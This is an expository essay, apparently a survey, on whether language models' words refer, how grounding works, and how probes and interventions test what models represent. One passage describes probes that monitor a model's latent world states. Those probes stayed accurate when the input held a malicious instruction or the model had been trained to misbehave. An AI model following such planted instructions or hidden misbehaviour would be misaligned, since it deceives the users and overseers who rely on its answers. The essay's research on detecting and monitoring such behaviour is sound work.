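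Piantadosi and Hill think that language models have learned many such relations. Human concepts shaped the text, so one can infer something about the concepts from it, as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also mention AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. They say that whether a particular language model has learned the right relations is an empirical question that can be answered only by examining its internal states.

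They concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but they treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role. So they agree with Bender and Koller about what the octopus can't do, and mostly disagree about whether to call what it has "meaning".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that conceptual role is not enough to determine the meaning of even "and". A system that goes from "A and B" to A, and from A and B separately to "A and B", follows the rules for conjunction. But an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of truth and falsity. We can add that if the system's rules preserve falsity instead of truth, the word that follows them means "or", because A is false whenever "A or B" is false, and "A or B" is false whenever A and B are both false. To rule this out, we have to know that the sentences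 the system accepts are supposed to be true.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) tries to connect structure to the world. It starts from the idea that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, arrive at similar patterns of relations. It suggests that a language model's outputs are grounded if the model has the right patterns and those patterns have the right causes. The warehouse shows why both conditions are needed. If we already know that "heavy" means heavy and "sealed" means sealed, we can work out which box each name refers to from the pattern of facts across the four worlds. For example, only box b is both heavy and sealed in every world. But if the predicates can be reinterpreted, or if two boxes are exactly alike, we also need the causes.

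### Whether language models inherit reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think that the octopus argument leaves out where the strings come from. Suppose Luke reads a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, falsely stating that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and sends it to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, even though Kurt Gödel proved the theorem and Luke could not tell the two men apart. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing about anyone. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

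Putnam's example of Twin Earth supports the view that what a word refers to can depend on the word's history. On Twin Earth, the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people on each planet had used the word for.

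A language model's training data also has a history, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if nothing in the network represents it. Bender and Koller ask whether a system can learn the relation between words and things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words stand in that relation. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano although Luke could not pick him out of a crowd, and the word "coconut", as used by Bender and Koller's octopus, might refer to coconuts in the same way.

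Hattiangadi and Schoubye use English* to argue against the view that language models are sensitive to whether their text is intelligible. It is a fair objection to that view, but not to Mandelkern and Linzen's. Two identical networks, one trained on English and the other on English*, would be like the two populations who say "water". Their internal states would be the same, but their words would refer to different things.

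The open question is whether a language model belongs to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument that it does. They allow that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, but they warn against setting a higher standard for language models than for children. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner note that Putnam's standard was fairly high, since he thought speakers must intend their word to refer to the same kind of stuff that others use it for. Millière and Buckner would like to see experiments on whether language models can meet such conditions.

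Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models cannot have even implicit intentions of this kind. One of their reasons is that "bat" has the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to a piece of sports equipment. This is true only of the vectors that enter the network. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains that the network then adjusts each word's vector to its context, so "play" in "the children play" gets a different vector from "play" in "theatrical play". This removes one reason for thinking that language models can't have such intentions, though it doesn't show that they do.

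They have a stronger objection to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who proposed in 2021 that a name used by an AI system can refer to the dominant source of the information the system received with that name in training. Suppose the dominant source for "Muhammad" is a famous boxer. Then a bank's chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. A causal theory therefore has to take account of the current conversation as well as the training data.

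Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raise a different problem in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). On the library view, a language model's text, like a photocopy, gets its meaning from what people wrote. New names are hard for this view to explain. Suppose a dispatcher describes a box that has just arrived and asks a chatbot to name it, and the chatbot replies, "Let's call it Dent." Nobody has used "Dent" for this box before, so the name can't have inherited its reference. Perhaps the dispatcher gives the name its reference by accepting it. If not, the chatbot has named the box, which a photocopier cannot do.

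Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send sensible messages, including "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. If so, having only text as input does not prevent reference. But Izzy is a human who presumably wants things and intends to communicate, so a critic can accept that he refers to Peano and deny that the same follows for a language model.

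### Whether they avoid the grounding problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem and do not solve it. They compare two routes from a person's question h to a set of propositions. On one route the person consults reliable texts and interprets them, which gives the set P_human(h). On the other the person prompts a language model and interprets its answer, which gives P_AI(h). The answer is sound if

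P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if it contains nothing that the person could not have obtained from the texts. This is a different standard from truth. A shop's support chatbot that correctly answers a question about programming fails it, because the shop's texts do not cover programming.

Floridi and colleagues also include a relation of experience between people and the world. The language model produces sentences without this experience. People saw snow, touched it and argued about it before writing "Snow is white". The model learns that people write this sentence, and its readers interpret it. It succeeds by using the grounding that other people's words already have.

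Mandelkern and Linzen could accept nearly all of this. Luke also depends on other people's contact with Peano, and his word still refers. Floridi and colleagues reply to similar views that any reference a language model gets this way is derivative, because the model has no contact of its own. But Luke has had no contact with Peano either, so the difference between him and the model must lie in his other experiences or in his responsibility for what he says. Floridi and colleagues insist on both, but they don't show that a particular word needs them in order to refer.

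In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) rejects the demand for grounding altogether. He argues that we don't ask whether a calculator understands what "1 + 2" truly means, and that using "justice" correctly only requires mastering its relations to "law", "fairness" and thousands of other words. This is persuasive for "justice", but Borchmann follows the linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that speakers must take the meaning of certain words as self-evident, since otherwise all definitions would be circular. The grounding problem is how a machine gets the meanings of those words.

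*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* argues that the appeal to history explains how a language model's words are connected to earlier uses, but not what reference is, if it is neither acquaintance with an object nor a bare chain of uses. Field raised the same objection, and the historical theory was supposed to answer it.

### Feedback, cameras and robot arms

Developers now train language models on people's ratings of their answers as well as on text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that this can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, because raters reward answers for being true, which is a standard from outside the text. Schüle doubts that this training makes much difference, since it mainly adjusts the output and leaves the internal representations largely unchanged.

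Cameras connect a machine's words to things more directly. Floridi and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues, who tested language models and vision-language models using separate symbols for things in the surroundings and for words. A matching scene raised the probability of the right word by more than the co-occurrence of the symbols would predict. Wu and colleagues also found the parts of the network that carried information from the scene to the word, and disabling some of these parts made the predictions worse.

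Floridi and colleagues accept the result but deny that it shows grounding. In their view, an image file is another representation, so the network has only learned to match representations with one another. They say the same about robots, which they think process sensor data without experiencing the world. But the human brain also works with signals from the eyes, so Floridi and colleagues need to explain why those signals amount to contact with the world and a camera's do not. They mention the richness of human perception and its place in social life, and they concede that whether a sufficiently sophisticated robot could have such contact is contentious.

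Even if cameras and arms can ground a robot's words, the robot may not use them to do so. Xie and Alanwar tested two families of robot policies, networks that turn images and instructions into movements. When only the instruction identified the task, one policy carried it out in 97% of trials. In scenes whose layout already identified the task, the same design ignored a conflicting instruction every time. The second family obeyed the conflicting instruction in 28% of these trials and completed neither task in 42%. In training, the layout had made the words unnecessary, and the first policy had stopped using them. An observer who saw it only in familiar scenes would have thought it understood its instructions.

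Xie and Alanwar compare language to a codebook that a community maintains. Text contains the entries and the relations between them, while the senses supply the content. They compare a language model without sensors to a person born blind. Such a person learns from conversation what animals look like, and agrees with sighted people about most aspects of their appearance but less about their colour.

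### Which disagreements are about facts

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose that anyone who claims that a system's symbols are grounded should first declare a standard. The standard may concern the objects that words refer to, the inferences they support or the social commitments they create, and a system can meet one standard and fail another. The auditor then checks, among other things, whether individual symbols have the right meanings, whether new combinations do, and whether the mechanism responsible belongs to the system or to the person testing it. In their small example, an agent in a grid world interpreted each individual symbol accurately but failed on a combination it had not seen in training, even though combining its own interpretations by the declared rule would have given the right answer.

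Their approach helps to sort the disagreements about language models:

| Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Does a language model represent the two meanings of "bat" differently? | examine its internal states |
| Did training on people's ratings change what those states track? | compare them before and after |
| Does the instruction determine which object a robot picks up? | change the instruction and keep the scene |
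| Does a speaker need an intention to defer to the community? | develop a theory of reference that also works for people |
| Is inherited reference enough for "meaning" or "grounding"? | decide how to use the word |

The first three questions are empirical, but the last is mostly verbal, as is much of the dispute between Piantadosi and Hill and their critics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which researchers split about evenly on whether language models trained only on text could ever understand language. Without an agreed definition of "understand", we can't tell how many of them disagreed about what the machines could do.

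Philosophers try to settle the question about intentions by testing their answers against cases such as Luke, Izzy and the aardvark, not by running an experiment or choosing how to use a word. A theory that gets the human cases wrong is a bad theory, whatever it implies about machines. In the theories that handle those cases best, reference depends on history and on the surrounding community. If they are right, inspecting the network is not enough to show what its words refer to.

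For the warehouse robot, an engineer can at least find out which link in the causal chain its words follow. Suppose a worker swaps the labels on boxes a and c while the robot is charging, and a dispatcher then orders it to fetch box c. If the robot brings the box now labeled "c", its word follows the label. If it brings the original box c, which it might recognize by a dent or its weight, its word follows the box.

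## Testing whether a language model carries these meanings

A language model has no hand-written inventory for an inspector to check, so researchers have to look for other evidence that it carries meanings. They can ask three questions:

1. Does the language model answer as the semantics predicts, even for sentences it has never met?
2. Do the probabilities it gives to texts reflect which sentences entail which?
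3. Do its internal states represent the situation that a text describes, and do they combine the meanings of words as the grammar requires?

The tests can give different results. A large enough table of questions and answers about the warehouse would pass the first test without combining anything. A network could also have correct internal representations of the boxes and still answer wrongly.

### Answers to new sentences

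The experiments on "believes", "must" and "might" and the tests of translation into logic bear on the first question. But a right answer is evidence of composition only if the language model could not have got it from a similar sentence in its training data. One way to ensure this is to control that data.

A learner that has seen "The box is sealed" become "Is the box sealed?" could have learned to move either the first "is" in the sentence or the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The box that is heavy is sealed". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the box that heavy is sealed?", while moving the "is" of the main clause gives the correct question, "Is the box that is heavy sealed?" Only the second rule treats "the box that is heavy" as a unit, as Montague's method also must.

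*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes two experiments of this kind. In 2018 researchers trained recurrent networks, an older design, to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned the rule about the first word. In 2025 other researchers trained language models on the same data with a more realistic objective, and the models learned the rule about structure. So the training sentences alone did not determine which rule a network would learn.

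Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt are less impressed in their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026). English speakers reject both "What did the dispatcher ignore the claim that the robot sealed?" and "It is box c that the dispatcher ignored the claim that the robot sealed", and linguists explain both judgments by one restriction. Language models are sensitive to the restriction in some questions. But Lidz and Howitt report that evidence for it in one construction can make a language model stop applying it in another, which suggests that the model has not learned a single rule.

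Invented words are another control. Some critics asked language models to pretend that "glart" names a kind of alien and also means "to please", and then to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald were unsure of the answer themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics had intended, and added that the answer might change if the new verb assigned its subject and object the opposite roles from "please". This is only one prompt, and Futrell and Mahowald do not generally endorse judging language models that way.

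To test quantifiers, a tester can change only the determiner and keep the situation fixed. In w1, "Some heavy box is sealed" is true, but the same sentence with "every" or "no" is false. A language model that relied on how often "heavy", "box" and "sealed" occur together would tend to give the same answer for all three. To test scope, the tester needs a question with only one reading, such as "Is there a box that every robot scanned?", because a question like "Did every robot scan a box?" has more than one.

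### Entailment in the probabilities of texts

A language model assigns a probability to every text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that if people chose their sentences in certain ways, these probabilities would determine which sentences entail which others.

In their simplest case, a speaker picks at random among the sentences that are true in the speaker's world, and each is equally likely. A mark that ends the text is one of the options and counts as always true. Let n(w) be the number of options at w, and let x(w) be 1 if sentence x is true at w and 0 if it is false. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Readers of the text cannot see which world the speaker is in, so we average over the worlds:

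p(xy) = Σ p(w) · x(w)/n(w) · y(w)/n(w).

The theorem states that x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx). In other words, a speaker who has just said x is exactly as likely to say y as to repeat x. To prove it, subtract one probability from the other. Since x(w) is 0 or 1, x(w) · x(w) = x(w), so

p(xx) − p(xy) = Σ p(w) · x(w) · (1 − y(w)) / n(w)².

No term in this sum is negative. If every world has nonzero probability, a term is positive exactly when x is true and y is false at that world. So the sum is zero if and only if there is no world where x is true and y is false, which is what it means for x to entail y.

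To apply this to the warehouse, suppose the four worlds are equally likely and the speakers have only three sentences: C, "c is sealed"; E, "Every heavy box is sealed"; and S, "Some heavy box is sealed".

| World | C | E | S | End mark | n(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | false | false | true | true | 2 |
| w2 | true | true | true | true | 4 |
| w3 | false | true | true | true | 3 |
| w4 | true | true | true | true | 4 |

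C is true only at w2 and w4, and E is also true at both, so p(CE) and p(CC) both equal ¼(1/16 + 1/16) = 1/32. Because they are equal, C entails E. In the other direction, p(EC) = 1/32 = 9/288, but p(EE) = ¼(1/16 + 1/9 + 1/16) = 17/288. The difference of 8/288 comes from w3, where E is true and C is false, so E does not entail C.

But C entails E only because boxes a and b are sealed in all four worlds. If some speakers lived in a world where box b was heavy and open and box c was sealed, p(CE) would be lower than p(CC). So the theorem cannot distinguish a logical consequence from one that depends on a fact true in every speaker's world. S is true in all four worlds, so it has the same probabilities in these texts as a sentence that is true by logic alone. The worlds in the theorem are really belief states, because speakers may be wrong about the boxes as long as they choose sentences they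 believe.

### Speakers who avoid saying the obvious

People do not choose truths at random. They try to tell their listeners something new without talking for too long, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed. The second theorem of Merrill and colleagues is about speakers like this. In world w, after saying x, such a speaker says y with a probability proportional to

exp(α · I(y | x; w) − c(y)).

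Here I is the information that y adds for a listener who has already understood x, c(y) is the cost of saying y (its length, for example), and α is the weight on informativeness, as in the rational speech act framework. Writing $ for the end mark, the condition for x to entail y becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

After someone says y, repeating it or stopping tells the listener nothing new, so the ratio on the right depends only on the effort of saying y and of stopping. If x entails y, saying y after x also adds no information, so the two ratios are equal.

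The ratios also remove influences on probability that are unrelated to entailment. For example, Futrell and Mahowald point out that the language model GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only 2⁻⁵⁵, because the second uses rarer words. Since y occurs on both sides of the equation, the effect of its word frequencies cancels out.

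*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an erratum to this theorem. The equation can also hold if y almost contradicts x. In most worlds where x is true, a speaker would never add such a y. But in the few where y is also true, it is very informative, so speakers are much more likely to say it. When we average over the worlds, the two effects can cancel. Passing the test therefore proves entailment only if we can rule out near contradictions.

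Applying the test by counting sentences in a collection of texts would also require a huge amount of text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that sentences of four words would require about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and that sentences of ten words would require about 10¹⁷. The number grows so fast because they assumed that each extra word makes a sentence about 21 times rarer. By the same formula, the five-word sentence "Every heavy box is sealed" would require about 10¹¹ training sentences.

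A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, so it might need less text. But people rarely say the same thing twice in a row, so a model can predict ordinary text very well and still badly estimate p(yy), the probability of the sentence y occurring twice in a row.

Merrill and colleagues first tried the test on artificial texts. Their simulated speakers had three possible worlds and seven utterances, one for each non-empty set of worlds. The researchers trained a simple language model that predicts each utterance from the previous two, using up to ten million texts. As the theorem predicts, the two sides of the equation were much closer for pairs with entailment than for other pairs.

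### The test on real language models

In 2024 Merrill and colleagues applied the test to English, using language models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They took logarithms to turn the equation into a score:

log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$).

The score should be about 0 if x entails y and higher if it does not. They calculated it for thousands of sentence pairs that people had already labelled as entailing or not, and measured how well it separated the two groups. On their measure, 50 is chance, and 100 means that every entailing pair scored lower than every non-entailing pair.

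The score separated the groups better than chance on all four general collections of pairs, and better than a method that used only sentence lengths, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Entailed sentences had higher scores, so people seemed more likely to add a sentence if it followed from the last one. This pattern was stronger in language models that were better at predicting text. It also appeared when Merrill and colleagues left out contradictions, and when they used a regression to set the weights of the four terms.

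They also tested pairs that each isolated one construction. Pairs with "all" and "some" followed the reversed pattern, as did active-to-passive pairs, but pairs with "and" and "or" mostly followed the original theory.

One possible explanation is that writers often state what already follows from their earlier sentences. To test this, Merrill and colleagues took groups of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, and looked for cases where the first five entailed the sixth. After checking by hand, they found such cases at rates between 0.24% and 1.88%. By a cautious estimate, speakers who always avoided redundancy should produce them less than once in 20,000 sentences.

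About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated something, often for emphasis. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a reviewer's overall verdict after a list of complaints. Repetition does not seem to explain the reversal. If speakers repeated themselves only because the listener might have missed something, stating x several times before y should have restored the original pattern, but it did not. Merrill and colleagues therefore prefer to explain the reversal by conclusions. Suppose a log contains the sentences "Boxes a, b and c are taped shut. So every heavy box is sealed." The first sentence makes the second easier to understand, so a writer has a reason to include both. If this effect were large enough, entailed sentences would get the higher scores. But the explanation does not predict the difference between "and" and "or", and the language models could also have estimated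 the probabilities wrongly.

A sentence and its consequence also usually share a topic and many words. A language model could give the consequence a high probability for that reason alone, and controlling for length does not remove this effect. Pairs such as "All the boxes are sealed" and "Some of the boxes are sealed" are better evidence, because the words overlap equally in either order but the entailment holds in only one. The results make it likely that these language models had learned something about entailment, but the test is not reliable, because a user would have to know in advance which constructions reverse the sign.

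### Decoding a described situation

The third question concerns activations, the lists of numbers a network computes at each layer for each word or piece of a word. To find out what they contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict some fact, such as whether the key is in the chest.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes an early experiment with the language models BART and T5. Simple probes of the models' activations could identify the current properties and relations of the things in a story, and changing the activations changed the models' output in predictable ways. The paper compares the models' internal representations to dynamic semantics.

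Such a probe decides the truth of one proposition at a time. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* points out that it does not use the proposition's structure. The probes in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) do use it. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", one set of probes finds the names and occupations. A second step matches each name to an occupation, using a part of the activations where "Greg" resembles "nurse" more than it resembles "physicist". The output is a list of propositions in logical notation: WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

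Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple English sentences with a fixed pattern, but the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. The researchers then tried three conditions in which the language models gave answers that did not fit the text: the text contained a malicious instruction, the model had been trained to misbehave, or the model relied on gender stereotypes. The decoded propositions remained correct in all three, so an incorrect answer does not show that the language model failed to represent the text.

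The method has a narrow range so far. Feng and colleagues worked with a finite list of predicates and properties, and training a probe requires knowing the right answers for the training texts. A text that describes one definite situation also cannot show whether a network represents several possible worlds. A harder test would give the network only "Box c is heavy". A probe for sealed(c) should then find neither "true" nor "false". If the text continues "Every heavy box is sealed", the probe should find "true", although "Box c is sealed" appears nowhere in the text.

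### A control for probes

A probe may succeed because the information was already available in the words. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes to predict the locations of places and the dates of people and events from the activations of Llama 2, and described the results as evidence for the ingredients of a world model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated part of this work using static word vectors instead of a language model. These vectors record which words tend to occur near each other. Each word has the same vector in every context, and the vector for a longer name is the average of its words' vectors.

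The averages accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in location across about 40,000 places, and 42% to 57% of the variation in year of death across about 38,000 historical figures. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had reached 88% to 91%. When Barenholtz used vectors for particular Wikipedia entries, so that people with the same name had different vectors, the results matched those of the language models Pythia-2.8B for location and Llama-2-7B for year of death. Words such as "Seine" and "baguette" occur near the names of French towns, so a probe can learn that a town is in France without anything that could reasonably be called a map.

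This does not affect the result about Greg and Laura in the same way. "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist" and "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse" contain the same words, so their averages are identical and no probe on those averages could tell them apart. A probe can decode who has which job only from a representation that depends on how the words are combined.

Even a probe that passes this control shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

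### How language models keep track of boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined probes with such interventions. Its texts first listed the contents of seven boxes, then gave instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". The text ended with "Box 1 contains the", and the language model had to continue it.

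One way to do this, suggested by dynamic semantics, is to keep a record of all seven boxes and update it after every instruction. If the language model CodeLlama 13B had done so, probes should have been able to read the location of every object at the end of the text. For objects that the text mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. But probes that only classified whether an object was in the box being asked about were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. Other probes easily detected which objects the text had mentioned.

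Tang and colleagues concluded that the language model gathers the information about one box when the last phrase makes clear which box matters, rather than keeping a record of every box. They also found no sign that it worked through the instructions one by one in successive layers. Earlier researchers had found such a process in small networks trained specially to follow rearrangements. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses probes and interventions to study this kind of problem. Tang and colleagues suspect that their result differs from the earlier one because their texts name the objects directly, so a language model can find them without updating anything.

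The treatment of "remove" is the most relevant to composition. The effect of "Remove the hat from Box 0" should depend on both the hat and the box. Probes found a signal for removal inside CodeLlama at the word for the object and at the number of the box. Erasing the signal at the object made the model mention the object again, but erasing it at the box did not. CodeLlama was therefore treating the instruction as "Do not mention the hat".

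The original tests could not reveal this, because each object occurred in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three new tests in which the shortcut gives a wrong answer. The table shows how often the language models left out an object they should have mentioned.

| Instruction | Correct answer | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove the hat from Box 0, when it is in Box 3 | the hat is still in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
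| remove the pill from Box 0, when Box 3 also has one | a pill is still in Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | the peach is in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

In the first two tests, erasing the removal signal at the best layer brought back the object in 59% to 74% of the failures. The signal was therefore causing most of the errors, which supports the explanation. Erasing it worked less well in the third test, where the language model also had to get the order of the instructions right.

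These language models had to answer immediately. Writing out the steps would help, because each step would involve only a short piece of text. Current models are also much stronger. The experiment is mainly valuable for its method. CodeLlama often answered the original tests correctly without having the right meaning for "remove", and the researchers examined the model's internals to work out where it would fail.

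### Vectors that combine like functions

If a network does combine meanings, it has to do so with lists of numbers. Well before the current language models, researchers worked out by hand how this might be done. *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics* (2013) motivates this work by explaining that formal semantics can turn a sentence into logic but does badly at tasks such as sorting documents by topic, where similarity is not strictly a matter of truth. Word vectors are good at similarity but do not explain how a sentence's meaning depends on its grammar.

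In 2010 Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark proposed using a sentence's grammar to determine how to multiply its word vectors. In "Frege in Space" (2014), Marco Baroni and colleagues made a related proposal to represent some words as vectors and others as operations on vectors. As in Montague's semantics, each grammatical category has a matching kind of meaning. *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015) traces this correspondence to Montague's "Universal Grammar".

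Here is a small example. Represent box a as (1, 0, 0), box b as (0, 1, 0) and box c as (0, 0, 1). A transitive verb is then a matrix, with a row for each thing that might do the hitting and a column for each thing that something might hit. If the only event was that box b hit box c, "hit" has this matrix:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix by the vector for box c gives the third column, (0, 1, 0). This vector is the meaning of "hit box c" and represents the set {b}. To include the subject, we multiply the entries of its vector by the matching entries of this one and sum the products. For box b this gives 0·0 + 1·1 + 0·0 = 1, so "Box b hit box c" is true. For "Box c hit box b", the verb phrase is the second column, (0, 0, 0), and the result is 0, so the sentence is false. Averaging the word vectors would have given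 both sentences the same vector.

This matrix of ones and zeros gives the same results as Montague's function for "scanned" when both noun phrases are names. In the actual proposals, the numbers come from texts. The vector for "box" might record how often the word occurs near "tape" or "lift", and the result for a sentence may be another vector instead of a truth value. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman checked part of Coecke and colleagues' system in Rocq and proved that equivalent ways of combining the words give the same result. But the system does not determine what numbers the words should have, and two sentences with similar vectors need not entail each other. For example, "Box c is sealed" and "Box c is unsealed" occur in very similar contexts but contradict each other.

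"Every" is harder to represent than "hit" because matrix multiplication can't compute it. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the result for a sum of vectors is the sum of their results. Suppose box b is the only sealed box, and we test whether every box in a set is sealed, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The result is 1 for {b} and 0 for {c}. The vector for {b, c} is the sum of the vectors for {b} and {c}, so matrix multiplication would give 1. The correct result is 0, because c is not sealed.

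We can fix this by comparing two products, A·B and A·A, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If A and B represent sets, A·B is the number of things in both, so A is a subset of B exactly when A·B = A·A. In w1 the heavy boxes are A = (0, 1, 1) and the sealed ones are B = (1, 1, 0). A·B is 1 and A·A is 2, so "Every heavy box is sealed" is false. The simple entailment theorem works the same way, because p(xy) is a product of this kind, with one entry for each world, weighted by p(w)/n(w)². Modern language models can make such comparisons in principle, because their operations are not all linear.

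### The dispute over content words

In their original article, Futrell and Mahowald recommended distributional semantics as the theory of content words such as "lion", and contrasted it with formal semantics. Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas objected in a commentary that formal semantics never tried to give such a theory. They argued that nobody knows what concepts are, so semanticists sensibly use a placeholder for the concept of a lion and study how it combines with other meanings. Anyone can fill the placeholder with the theory of concepts they prefer, including one based on vectors.

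The two sides also disagreed about "green tea", which means more than tea that is green but is not a complete idiom like "kick the bucket". Futrell and Mahowald took such phrases to show that compositionality is a matter of degree. Goodale and Mascarenhas replied that "green tea" has both an ordinary compositional meaning, which someone could use for tea dyed green, and a conventional one. In their view, phrases differ in how similar these two meanings are. They added that discarding formal semantics would mean losing theories of human reasoning that borrow from it.

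Futrell and Mahowald answered with a comparison to genetics. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance were a great achievement that later work on DNA did not refute, but it would be strange to insist that only Mendel's ratios are the real study of inheritance. They also think that if the structures of formal semantics are central to knowing a language, researchers should be able to recover them from any system that knows one. Hand-made vector systems were too difficult to scale up. Futrell and Mahowald suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that language models may have learned through training what "Frege in Space" was aiming for, a complete version of Montague's semantics in vectors.

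The placeholder method worked well in the derivation of "Every heavy box is sealed", which did not depend on what tape is. It works less well for a machine that has to reason about boxes. Inferring "Box c is not light" from "Box c is heavy" depends on the content of "heavy" and "light", and working out what a fake seal lacks also depends on the content of the words. Goodale and Mascarenhas could accept this and say that explaining such content is a job for others.

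Futrell and Mahowald's claim about recovering the structures is also open to question, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. CodeLlama removed objects correctly in the original tests without having the correct meaning of "remove". Futrell and Mahowald could reply that its failures in the new tests show it did not fully know the word. But then their claim would apply only to systems that get the meanings right in every test, and researchers would first have to show that a language model does.

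A test for Montague's semantics can also be too easy to pass. Zadrozny proved that any assignment of meanings has a compositional version, so finding a function from the activations for the words to the activations for the sentence would show very little. A better test is whether "every" makes the same contribution wherever it occurs. Researchers could give a language model a description of w1 and the sentence "Every heavy box is sealed", then replace its activations for "every" with those for "some" from a different sentence, such as "Some new robot is charging". The model's verdict should change from false to true. With a description of w2, the verdict should stay true, because "Some heavy box is sealed" is also true there. If the warehouse has no heavy boxes, the verdict should change from true to false.
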